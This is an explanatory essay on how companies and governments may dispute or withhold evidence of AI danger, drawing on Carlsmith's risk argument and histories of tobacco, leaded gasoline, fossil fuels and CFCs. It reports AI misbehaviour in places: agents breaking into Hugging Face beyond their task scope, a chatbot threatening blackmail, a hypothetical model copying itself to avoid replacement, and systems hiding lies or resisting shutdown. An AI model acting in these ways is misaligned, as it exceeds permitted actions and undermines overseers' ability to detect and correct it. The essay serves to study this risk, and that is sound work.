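# Commercial and national-security incentives to dispute evidence of AI danger

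## Why agreement about danger matters, and what can prevent it

Companies, investors and governments may have commercial, political or military reasons to deny, play down or hide signs that an AI system is unsafe. These incentives most affect frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run many of the safety tests on their own models and earn money by selling access to them. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and want them to stay ahead of foreign competitors. The people who first see evidence of danger therefore often have something to lose by accepting it.

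The danger at issue is mostly misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Mild cases have already been documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that sent one user messages threatening blackmail, hacking and exposure, which nobody had intended. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are concerned about far more capable systems that could make long-range plans and resist shutdown.

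### The argument for catastrophe and its correction premise

A leading version of the argument comes from a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, military or business strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that represent accurately what gaining power over people would involve (65%).
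2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless (40%).
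6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures still open to human civilisation (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers.

The correction premise is the step in an AI risk argument that says whether society would notice and fix dangerous behaviour before the harm became irreversible. Carlsmith uses "correction" for cases in which people notice a system misbehaving and stop it from getting the power it seeks. Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system after a laboratory sees that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. A system that had hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers and left copies of itself there would be much harder to remove. In Carlsmith's argument, premise 5 mainly covers the possibility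 that correction fails, and the overall risk estimate is proportional to the probability assigned to it. Putting premise 5 at 80% and leaving the other premises unchanged gives about 10% overall, while putting it at 10% gives little more than 1%. Correction also affects premise 4, since Carlsmith's doubts about trillion-dollar failures rest partly on the hope that people will have responded to smaller ones.

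Carlsmith calls those smaller failures warning shots. Weak systems are easier to control and worse at hiding, so their misbehaviour should show early, and a frightening incident could bring recalls, new laws or international agreements. He thinks this might well be enough, but gives three reasons why it might not be. First, recognising a problem does not solve it, and a crude fix can make it worse. A system penalised for lying, for example, may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. Second, more capable systems may produce fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what humans will catch, which could give the false impression that earlier problems have gone away. Third, some developers may continue despite the warnings, either because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because they will accept more of it for profit, power or competitive advantage.

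When Carlsmith analyses the decision to deploy an AI system, he distinguishes what decision-makers believe about its safety from what they stand to gain or lose. A company with a great deal to gain may give the benefits more weight, and it may also come to believe, or find it convenient to claim, that the risk is small.

### Four conditions for correction

Correcting a dangerous AI system requires four conditions. First, somebody must detect the danger, which may not happen if the system behaves well for as long as misbehavior would be caught, perhaps until long after deployment. Second, those in a position to act must agree, sufficiently and in time, that the danger is real (the consensus condition). Third, at least one of them must have the means to act. Fourth, the action must come before the harm is irreversible, which gets harder if AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

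Other work on AI risk also separates agreeing about the danger from acting on it. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, identifies three obstacles to a worldwide ban on more powerful AI: humanity would struggle to agree that AI is an existential threat, many individual actors would have strong incentives to continue even so, and the actors are in a race that none of them can stop alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting AI development on demand. They could prepare it while they still disagree about whether they will ever need it.

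People can agree that an event happened and still disagree about what it means. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR called it a "misalignment incident". Großmann (2026) cites the case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment. A system can do harm by accident even if it is aligned, and may do none even if it is misaligned. Unless someone specified beforehand what was intended, people can later call almost any bad result "unintended".

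This objection is weaker against the Hugging Face attack than it would be against most incidents, because the classification did not rest on the damage alone. One agent had written, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Engineers who accept everything in the logs could still disagree about the cause. One might blame the model's objectives and want to retrain it. Another might want to fix the exercise, on the grounds that it was badly designed, gave the agents an impossible task and let them copy one another.

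People also disagree about what an incident implies for later systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear whether episodes such as the chatbot's threats to its user foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible, agree on the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether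 people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a sample of decision-makers, but the finding suggests why one more incident report may change few minds.

A record of success can also lead people to discount warnings. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Its nine earlier flights without disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before that launch.

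### Whose agreement counts

Who must agree that AI is dangerous depends on the action being considered. A company's board can hold back a model without persuading anyone outside the company. A law binding every developer in a country needs a majority of legislators, who will be listening to voters and to the companies. A worldwide halt would require rival governments to accept that the danger is real and that the others will comply. Scientists have little direct power over these decisions, but their agreement matters because boards, legislators and voters mostly cannot judge a technical result for themselves, so a visible split among experts gives them a reason to wait.

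Even scientific consensus does not guarantee action, as Carlsmith illustrates with climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, he described the problem as still unsolved and escalating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same difficulty for AI, where each party has an incentive to let the others bear the burden of a safety measure, even when everyone agrees it would help them all.

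*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race to build artificial general intelligence. Each competitor compares its payoff from leading, L, with its payoff from following, F. A disaster would strike leader and follower alike, so the loss from it, D, is part of both payoffs and cancels at the point where L = F. Suppose leading is worth 100 and following nothing, and both competitors expect to lose 30 in a disaster. Leading then yields 70 and following yields −30, a difference of 100. If a warning shot persuades both that the loss would be 60, the payoffs fall to 40 and −60, but the difference is still 100. In this model, a warning shot changes little unless it also changes the payoffs in some other way, for instance by prompting governments to impose liability on developers. The result depends heavily on the symmetry between leader and follower. The loss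 would not cancel for a government that thought its own restraint would make a disaster less likely.

Consensus is not necessary for action either. High-profile nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and Carlsmith thinks these cuts were plausibly harmful on balance. Public alarm can lead to action before experts agree, and that action can be a mistake. But there is also a principled case for acting before the science is settled. S. J. Green, who as head of research at British American Tobacco had helped its campaign to delay action on smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues, who quote him, argue that the amount of evidence required before acting should depend on the kind of rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to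 postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. For rules that make developers register models or report incidents, they argue, thin evidence is a reason to go ahead, because such rules produce the missing information. A duty to report incidents therefore needs far less agreement than a ban.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose an outside laboratory publishes a test in which a new AI model learns that engineers plan to replace it and, in a third of the trials, tries to copy itself to another server. An executive at the developer, a researcher employed by the developer and an academic who takes no money from any AI company all reject the result. All three say the scenario was too artificial to predict how the model would behave in ordinary use.

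People dispute a test that finds a model dangerous for different reasons. Some disagreement is honest uncertainty, which would remain even if nobody had a stake in the answer. An academic with no such stake might doubt the test, but she examines tests that models pass just as critically. Motivated belief is a sincere belief distorted by the believer's interest in its being true. A salaried researcher whose shares depend on the launch might search the test for flaws, as he never did with reassuring ones, and come to believe it is wrong. Strategic dispute means contesting or withholding evidence to delay action, whatever the speaker believes. An executive might attack the test without having decided whether it is right, because a month of public argument will keep the regulator from acting until the model is on sale.

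The three are hard to tell apart from outside. The executive's internal messages might reveal that she is being dishonest, and the researcher might change his mind after selling his shares. Job titles are a poor guide, since an executive can be honestly unconvinced and an academic may have built a reputation on the view that such tests are worthless. People can also have an interest in raising alarm. Carlsmith warns his readers that he chose to work on existential risk for a living, and that the people he talks to most about it are heavily selected for concern.

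*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) points to an obvious conflict of interest among AI researchers, chief executives and corporations whose livelihoods depend on the industry. This conflict makes it likely that some of them are biased, but it doesn't show which ones. In a later survey with the same title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) severely criticise the sceptics' arguments but say they cannot in good faith judge whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. Koçak and colleagues similarly limit their analysis to the reasoning that speakers express, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Even an objection made from a bad motive can be correct. For example, an executive who dismisses a test as too artificial may be right about the test, even if he raised the objection for commercial reasons.

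### Contesting, withholding and opposing action

An interested party's actions are easier to observe than its motives. It can contest the evidence, as all three people in the example do. It can withhold evidence, so that outsiders have nothing to argue about. Or it can accept the evidence but oppose acting on it, because action would cost too much or let a rival take the lead.

Casper and colleagues give Microsoft's Bing Chat as an example of a company withholding information. After Microsoft announced the assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. It may have wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than delay regulation, but researchers still didn't get the information. Companies can also avoid recording dangers in the first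 place. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice against writing them down, because an engineer's email about a design fault could later be used against the company in court.

Only contesting evidence and withholding it are disputes about evidence. A minister may accept that a test is sound but oppose a pause because it would let a rival power overtake. That minister has conceded the danger and disagrees about what to do. Elon Musk holds a similar position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation, and reports that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

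When someone calls the evidence "insufficient", it can be unclear whether they are disputing the evidence or the need to act on it. They may mean that the test was flawed, for example because it had too few trials. They may also want more proof than others do before accepting the drawbacks of action, and more trials may never satisfy that demand. This ambiguity was useful to the tobacco, leaded-gasoline and fossil fuel industries. The remedy also depends on the reason for the dispute. Independent replication can answer a complaint about the test, and a duty to disclose can bring out withheld results, but a government that accepts the danger and fears its rival more will need some assurance about the rival.

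## How the tobacco, leaded gasoline and fossil fuel industries delayed agreement

American cigarette companies called the evidence against smoking insufficient for more than forty years. Oil companies and makers of leaded gasoline defended their products in similar ways. Many of these industries' internal papers have since become public through lawsuits, leaks and archives, so historians can compare what people in the industries knew with what they told the public. They have found much manufactured doubt, which is an organised, funded effort to make evidence look weaker or more contested than it is. They have also found some honest uncertainty, and the mix varies from case to case.

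### Tobacco

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared lung cancer patients with other patients and found that heavy smoking was far more common among those with cancer. These comparisons could not rule out some other cause that smokers shared. But in 1953 the American press reported that cigarette tar had given mice cancer, which alarmed smokers.

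That December the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they believed the research could destroy their industry. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed that no company would promote its own cigarettes as less dangerous than a rival's. Evidence of this pact came out in a later federal lawsuit, which the D.C. Circuit appeals court summarised in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). Without the pact, competition could have exposed the danger. One company's research director had said in 1953 how wonderful it would be to get to a "cancer-free cigarette" first. The companies did later sell filtered and low-tar brands to worried smokers, without admitting that ordinary cigarettes caused disease.

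On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million Americans. They said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful, and that they would pay for research into the question.

To fund this research, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, had persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the committee had a first-year budget of $1.2 million and the support of 23 Hill & Knowlton employees. The firm also suggested questions to raise, such as why lung cancer had risen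 most among men when cigarette use had lately grown most among women. It was a fair question, but the answer did not help the industry. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women had taken up smoking later than men.

The committee mostly paid for research that could not settle the matter. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired its scientific board, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. It sponsored no epidemiology (the study of disease across populations), and Little refused animal experiments because he considered them relevant only to animals. In a 1989 survey, only one in six scientists with council grants said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

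Some people inside the tobacco companies accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer early. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm it. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. By 1963 senior managers in at least one company knew. That year Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, assessed how much a forthcoming report by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, would damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats his memo as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers. Executives' beliefs ten years earlier are less clear. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said that many officials in 1953 expected the charge against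 smoking to be proved false.

The most quoted document from this history is a 1969 proposal containing the line "Doubt is our product". Writers disagree about its origin. Gilbert, in *Tobacco*, attributes it to an executive at Brown & Williamson and describes the company as "owned by R. J. Reynolds". In 1969, however, Brown & Williamson belonged to British American Tobacco, and it merged with Reynolds only in 2004. The nine-page proposal is in the Brown & Williamson collection, numbered 690010951 to 690010959. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* names Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor at the company, as the probable author, because an adjacent memo shows who ordered the project.

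The advertising proposal described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and said a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". An accompanying list of objectives includes ridding millions of people of the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. The proposal is good evidence of strategic dispute, since its aim was to create a controversy. But it is poor evidence that the writer privately thought cigarettes killed people, because a salesman who had persuaded himself that they didn't could have written the same thing.

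In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, told its president that the industry had for nearly twenty years followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch quotes the memo.

The Surgeon General's 1964 report settled for most scientists whether smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966, and a 1970 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. In 1999 the federal government sued the companies under a racketeering law designed for organised crime. The companies replied that they had made their 1954 promises sincerely and had kept them. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired to deceive smokers, denied harms they knew about and suppressed research. She rejected the government's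 claim that they had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2009, but it had already ruled that the government could not use this law to take away the companies' past profits. The companies' largest payments were to the states, which had settled their own lawsuits in 1998 for more than $200 billion over 25 years. Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, was the only defendant that had broken with the others. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the authorities pursue the other companies, and Kessler imposed no injunction on it.

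### Leaded gasoline

In 1923 American filling stations began selling gasoline with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. General Motors had developed the additive and formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil to sell it. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, but not whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm the public.

In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. A company spokesman told reporters that he had no idea what had happened and that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17 deaths in all and hundreds of poisonings. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, and the manufacturers suspended production.

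The government had already passed up a chance to collect its own evidence. In 1922 a Public Health Service official opposed an investigation because it would take "perhaps a year", and advised relying on the industry for data. Surgeon General H. S. Cumming asked the chairman of DuPont, which manufactured the lead additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had developed the additive, replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but had done no experiments.

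Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, where Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that leaded gasoline endangered the public. The industry's main expert was Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist from the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that nobody should discard so useful a product because of opinions about what it might do, and said the companies would withdraw it if critics could show actual harm. The principle that harm must be shown before anyone acts is called the Kehoe rule. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu finds two ideas in it. The first is "cascading uncertainty", which means that a defender of the product can always find another open question because information is never perfect. The second is a lopsided comparison that counts the fuel's immediate benefits in full but its harms only as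 possibilities.

A committee of experts then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over many years might produce different results and asked the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government never funded the studies.

Kehoe did the research instead, at the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory, which he directed while also serving as Ethyl's medical director. Ethyl, DuPont and others funded the laboratory steadily, supplied equipment, and gave Kehoe access to their workers, which outside scientists lacked. Because he produced most of the data, officials consulted him when they set safety limits for lead. The European Environment Agency concludes that there was almost no independent research for several decades. The Kehoe rule required critics to prove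 harm, but Kehoe's sponsors controlled most of the resources needed to do so.

This dominance also kept a mistake from being corrected. In his early work, Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, and he concluded that some lead was normal and that harm began only above a threshold. A proper control group would have needed people without the exposure. Sampling the general population would not have revealed the error, because by mid-century almost everyone was breathing exhaust fumes.

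Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the problem while using lead measurements to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from ordinary air and dust kept contaminating his samples, so he needed an ultra-clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that typical Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, so a "normal" level was no evidence of safety. He could challenge Kehoe because he came from another discipline and did not need access to the plants. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, still left him off its 1971 panel on airborne lead.

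Patterson had shown contamination but not harm. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of schoolchildren from two towns near Boston. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, but those with the most lead scored four to five points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after the researchers allowed for differences between the families.

The US phase-out had begun by then. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded fuel for cars with catalytic converters, which lead destroys, and ordered refiners to reduce lead in other gasoline to protect health. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded fuel for its cars. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, the opposite of the Kehoe rule. The agency ordered a further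 cut in lead of about 90% in 1985, and sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles ended in 1996.

### Fossil fuels

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, knew about global warming by 1965. That year President Johnson's science advisers warned in a published report that burning fossil fuels could cause marked changes in climate by 2000. DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* (2018) reports that Frank Ikard, the API's president, passed the warning on to members at their annual meeting.

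By 1980 the American Petroleum Institute (API) had its own task force on carbon dioxide and climate. The API's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980) record a meeting at LaGuardia Airport that February, attended by representatives of Exxon, Texaco and Sohio. The task force's briefing, the API's *The CO2 Problem; Addressing Research Agenda Development* (1980), described "strong evidence" that the rise in carbon dioxide came mainly from fossil fuels. It projected 2.5°C of warming by 2038, with major economic consequences, and "globally catastrophic effects" at 5°C.

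In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet for the public which argued that developing domestic energy and using it more wisely could cut oil imports by as much as half within ten years. Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* compares the booklet with what scientists, and the API itself, had concluded. The API presented the astronomer Carl Sagan as reassuring about climate, although he had written that a rise of one or two degrees could be catastrophic. It cited the 1979 World Climate Conference in support of expanding fossil fuels, although the conference had called for urgent efforts to prevent harmful changes in climate. The API also left out what it knew about the danger.

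James Nelson, the task force's former director, told Inside Climate News that it was a fact-finding group that wanted to know whether emissions could be reduced (*Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too*). This is compatible with Franta's account, because the technical staff could have been investigating in good faith while colleagues who wrote for the public argued for more coal and synthetic fuel.

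Opposition became more organised when governments began to discuss binding cuts in emissions. In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against such cuts until it disbanded in 2002. The coalition publicly argued that the science was too uncertain. But its technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", and that the sceptics' alternative theories were unconvincing. The coalition dropped the passage about the sceptics from the final version.

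In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how much Exxon's scientists had understood by comparing every available warming projection those scientists had documented between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later observed. A climate model can fail this test just because someone guessed future emissions wrongly, so they also checked how much warming each model produced for a given increase in trapped heat. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade and were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists.

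Exxon publicly claimed that climate models were unreliable, although its own models agreed with everyone else's. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran accusing the company of exaggerating uncertainties and "feigning ignorance" about when warming would become measurable. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the company's projections would prove accurate, however, and its scientists published some of them in journals.

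The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that some of the same people took part in both the tobacco and climate disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research from 1979. He also co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later disputed the evidence on global warming. Another physicist, Fred Singer, challenged research on second-hand smoke, the ozone layer and climate.

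Oreskes and Conway argue that these men acted less for money than from a Cold War conviction that environmental regulation led towards socialism. If so, "motivated belief" describes their conduct better than "lying". The 1969 tobacco proposal had appealed to the same fear, since one of its objectives was to expose an attack on "the American free enterprise system". Their book covers disputes in which the doubters were wrong, so it cannot show how often industry-backed sceptics have been right.

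### DuPont changes sides

DuPont resisted regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but later called for their abolition. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making the chemicals if they proved a threat to health, but it argued for years that nobody had shown this. The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC use by roughly half.

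On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the pledge in a letter to three senators but said that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later the company set a goal of phasing out the most damaging CFCs altogether, and Heckert credited "important new information" from a panel of scientists assembled by NASA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Six months later the head of the EPA also called for a complete phase-out.

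DuPont's interests had also changed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) point out in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international regulation offered DuPont a new and potentially more profitable market in substitutes. The company had cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, because few customers would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. By 1988 it led the field in substitutes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported, and the market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year. CFCs brought in only about $600 million, roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

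The new evidence and the new interests arrived too close together for anyone to say which was decisive. DuPont reversed its position within days of the NASA report, which is consistent with having meant its promise. But DuPont could afford to do so, whereas cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead, and the oil companies' main business was the product causing the warming.

### How much of the delay was honest

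The length of each delay depends on when the evidence became strong and which action counts as the end of the delay. The table gives an early and a later action for each case.

| Case | First strong evidence | Binding action | Years | What honest uncertainty can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950: studies of lung cancer patients | 1966: US warning labels; 1971: end of US broadcast advertising | 16; 21 | Much of the 1950s, very little after 1964 |
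| Leaded gasoline | 1925: experts' warnings to the Surgeon General's conference | 1973: US limits ordered; 1996: end of US sales for road vehicles | 48; 71 | Much of the period before 1965, though the industry helped keep the question open |
| Fossil fuels | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences report on carbon dioxide | 2005: Kyoto Protocol in force, without the US; 2010: US greenhouse gas limits for new cars | 26; 31 | Doubt about the size and timing of warming until about 1995 |
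| CFCs | 1974: Molina and Rowland's hypothesis | 1978: US ban on most spray cans; 1989: Montreal Protocol in force | 4; 15 | Most of the period before 1985 |

The delay was longest for leaded gasoline, but only eight years of it came between Patterson's 1965 paper and the first federal limits. Most of it came earlier, when officials could truthfully say they had no proof of harm to the public. They had no proof because the government had left the research to the companies selling the product. People can therefore be sincerely uncertain even when their uncertainty results from somebody's interest.

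Governments also acted sooner when action cost less. The US government acted fastest on CFC spray cans, when the danger was still a hypothesis, because manufacturers had cheap alternatives. Cutting fossil fuel use was far more expensive and required rival countries to act together, so governments might still have taken many years to act even if everyone had agreed on the science in 1980. For that reason, nobody can attribute all 26 or 31 years to the Global Climate Coalition and its members.

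### Four marks of manufactured doubt

These cases suggest four signs that doubt about a danger is manufactured. The most incriminating is private knowledge that contradicts public statements, and there is evidence of this for both the tobacco companies and the Global Climate Coalition. Kehoe is harder to judge, because his published conclusions agreed with his public defence of lead, and he may well have believed both. Outsiders also tend to find this kind of evidence late, as with the tobacco documents, most of which became public only in the 1990s.

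Companies may also demand stronger proof as evidence arrives. Tobacco spokesmen dismissed studies of patients as mere statistics, while Little dismissed animal experiments because mice are not people. The only remaining proof would have been a deliberate experiment on humans, which no ethical scientist could run. As late as 1998, the chairman of Philip Morris said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking. Honest scientists also raise new objections to new studies, so it helps to ask people beforehand what result would change their minds. DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed a threat to health. When a report met that standard, the company announced that it would phase out the most damaging ones, though it gave no timetable.

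The third mark is selective publication of favourable results. The tobacco companies often kept damaging findings to themselves, and their joint research bodies funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for use in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how the industry's lawyers helped choose which research to fund. The overall picture could mislead even if every study was accurate. Exxon fits this pattern less well, because its scientists published projections that were bad for the company.

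The fourth is hidden funding or hidden control. In the dispute over second-hand smoke, the cigarette companies created a Center for Indoor Air Research to make the research they funded look independent, according to the D.C. Circuit. The companies announced that they were paying for the 1954 research committee but concealed how far they and their advisers directed it. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the whole campaign depended on giving academic scientists a financial tie to the industry. Industry-funded research can dominate a field even when its sponsors are known, as Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead for four decades.

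## How selective evidence keeps honest people in disagreement

An industry can prolong doubt about a danger without publishing anything false. When a question is hard, sound studies sometimes point the wrong way by chance, and someone who shares only those studies can mislead people who reason carefully and want the truth. Philosophers of science have modeled this process mathematically, partly to check whether the tobacco industry's campaign could have delayed agreement. Change might have been slow even without the campaign, because smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators.

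### A model of selective sharing

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists who choose between two actions. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is new, and the scientists know only that its success rate is slightly above or slightly below half. Its actual success rate is 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. In a dispute about a dangerous product, A might stand for leaving the product alone and B for restricting it.

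Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A stick with A and learn nothing new about B. The scientists share their results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Here it takes a simple form:

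new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)

The odds are the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it is worse. If ε is 0.1, the fraction equals 1.5, so a study with six successes and four failures multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. A study with four successes and six failures divides them by 2.25, and a tie leaves them unchanged.

The model also contains policymakers, who run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and apply the same rule. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results but passes on only the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. The propagandist does not invent any results and has no influence on the scientists. Even so, in many simulations the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain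 that it was worse.

### Why small studies help the propagandist

Suppose B's true success rate is 0.6. About 37% of 10-trial studies will show five or fewer successes, and about 3% of 100-trial studies will show 50 or fewer. Those figures include exact ties, which don't change anyone's beliefs. About 17% of the small studies and 1.7% of the large ones will misleadingly show B succeeding less than half the time.

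A community that can run 200 trials could divide them into twenty studies of 10 or two studies of 100. With twenty small studies, there is a 97% chance that at least one supports the wrong conclusion, and on average about three do. With two large studies, the chance is only 3%, so the propagandist usually has no misleading study to send.

A policymaker might start by giving B a 25% chance of being better. Twenty scientists each run a study of ten trials. Two of them report six successes each to her, which raises her estimate to 63%. If the propagandist also sends her three studies with four successes each, her estimate falls to 13%, even though all five studies are genuine and she has applied the rule correctly. Someone who saw all 200 trials would count about 120 successes and be almost certain that B was better.

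She mistakenly treats the five studies as if nobody had selected them. About three in twenty small studies will show more failures than successes if B works 60% of the time, compared with about thirteen if it works only 40% of the time. Three unfavourable studies are therefore good evidence for B if the reader knows there were twenty in all. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might correct for such filtering, but leave the method to future work. They also warn that some reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can permanently divide a community.

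In the simulations, policymakers are harder to mislead when the difference between A and B is bigger, because fewer studies come out wrong. They are also harder to mislead when they listen to more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often doesn't help. A policymaker who has time for ten experts learns no more when the field grows from twenty to fifty, while the propagandist gets more wrong results to choose from. Bigger studies help only if they are large relative to the effect. When B's advantage is only about 0.001, bigger studies give the wrong result slightly more often, at every size that Weatherall and colleagues examined, because fewer of them end in ties.

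A long scientific debate can stop scientists from settling too early on a wrong answer. But if the propagandist influences policymakers more than the scientists do, each extra round of debate moves the policymakers further from the truth.

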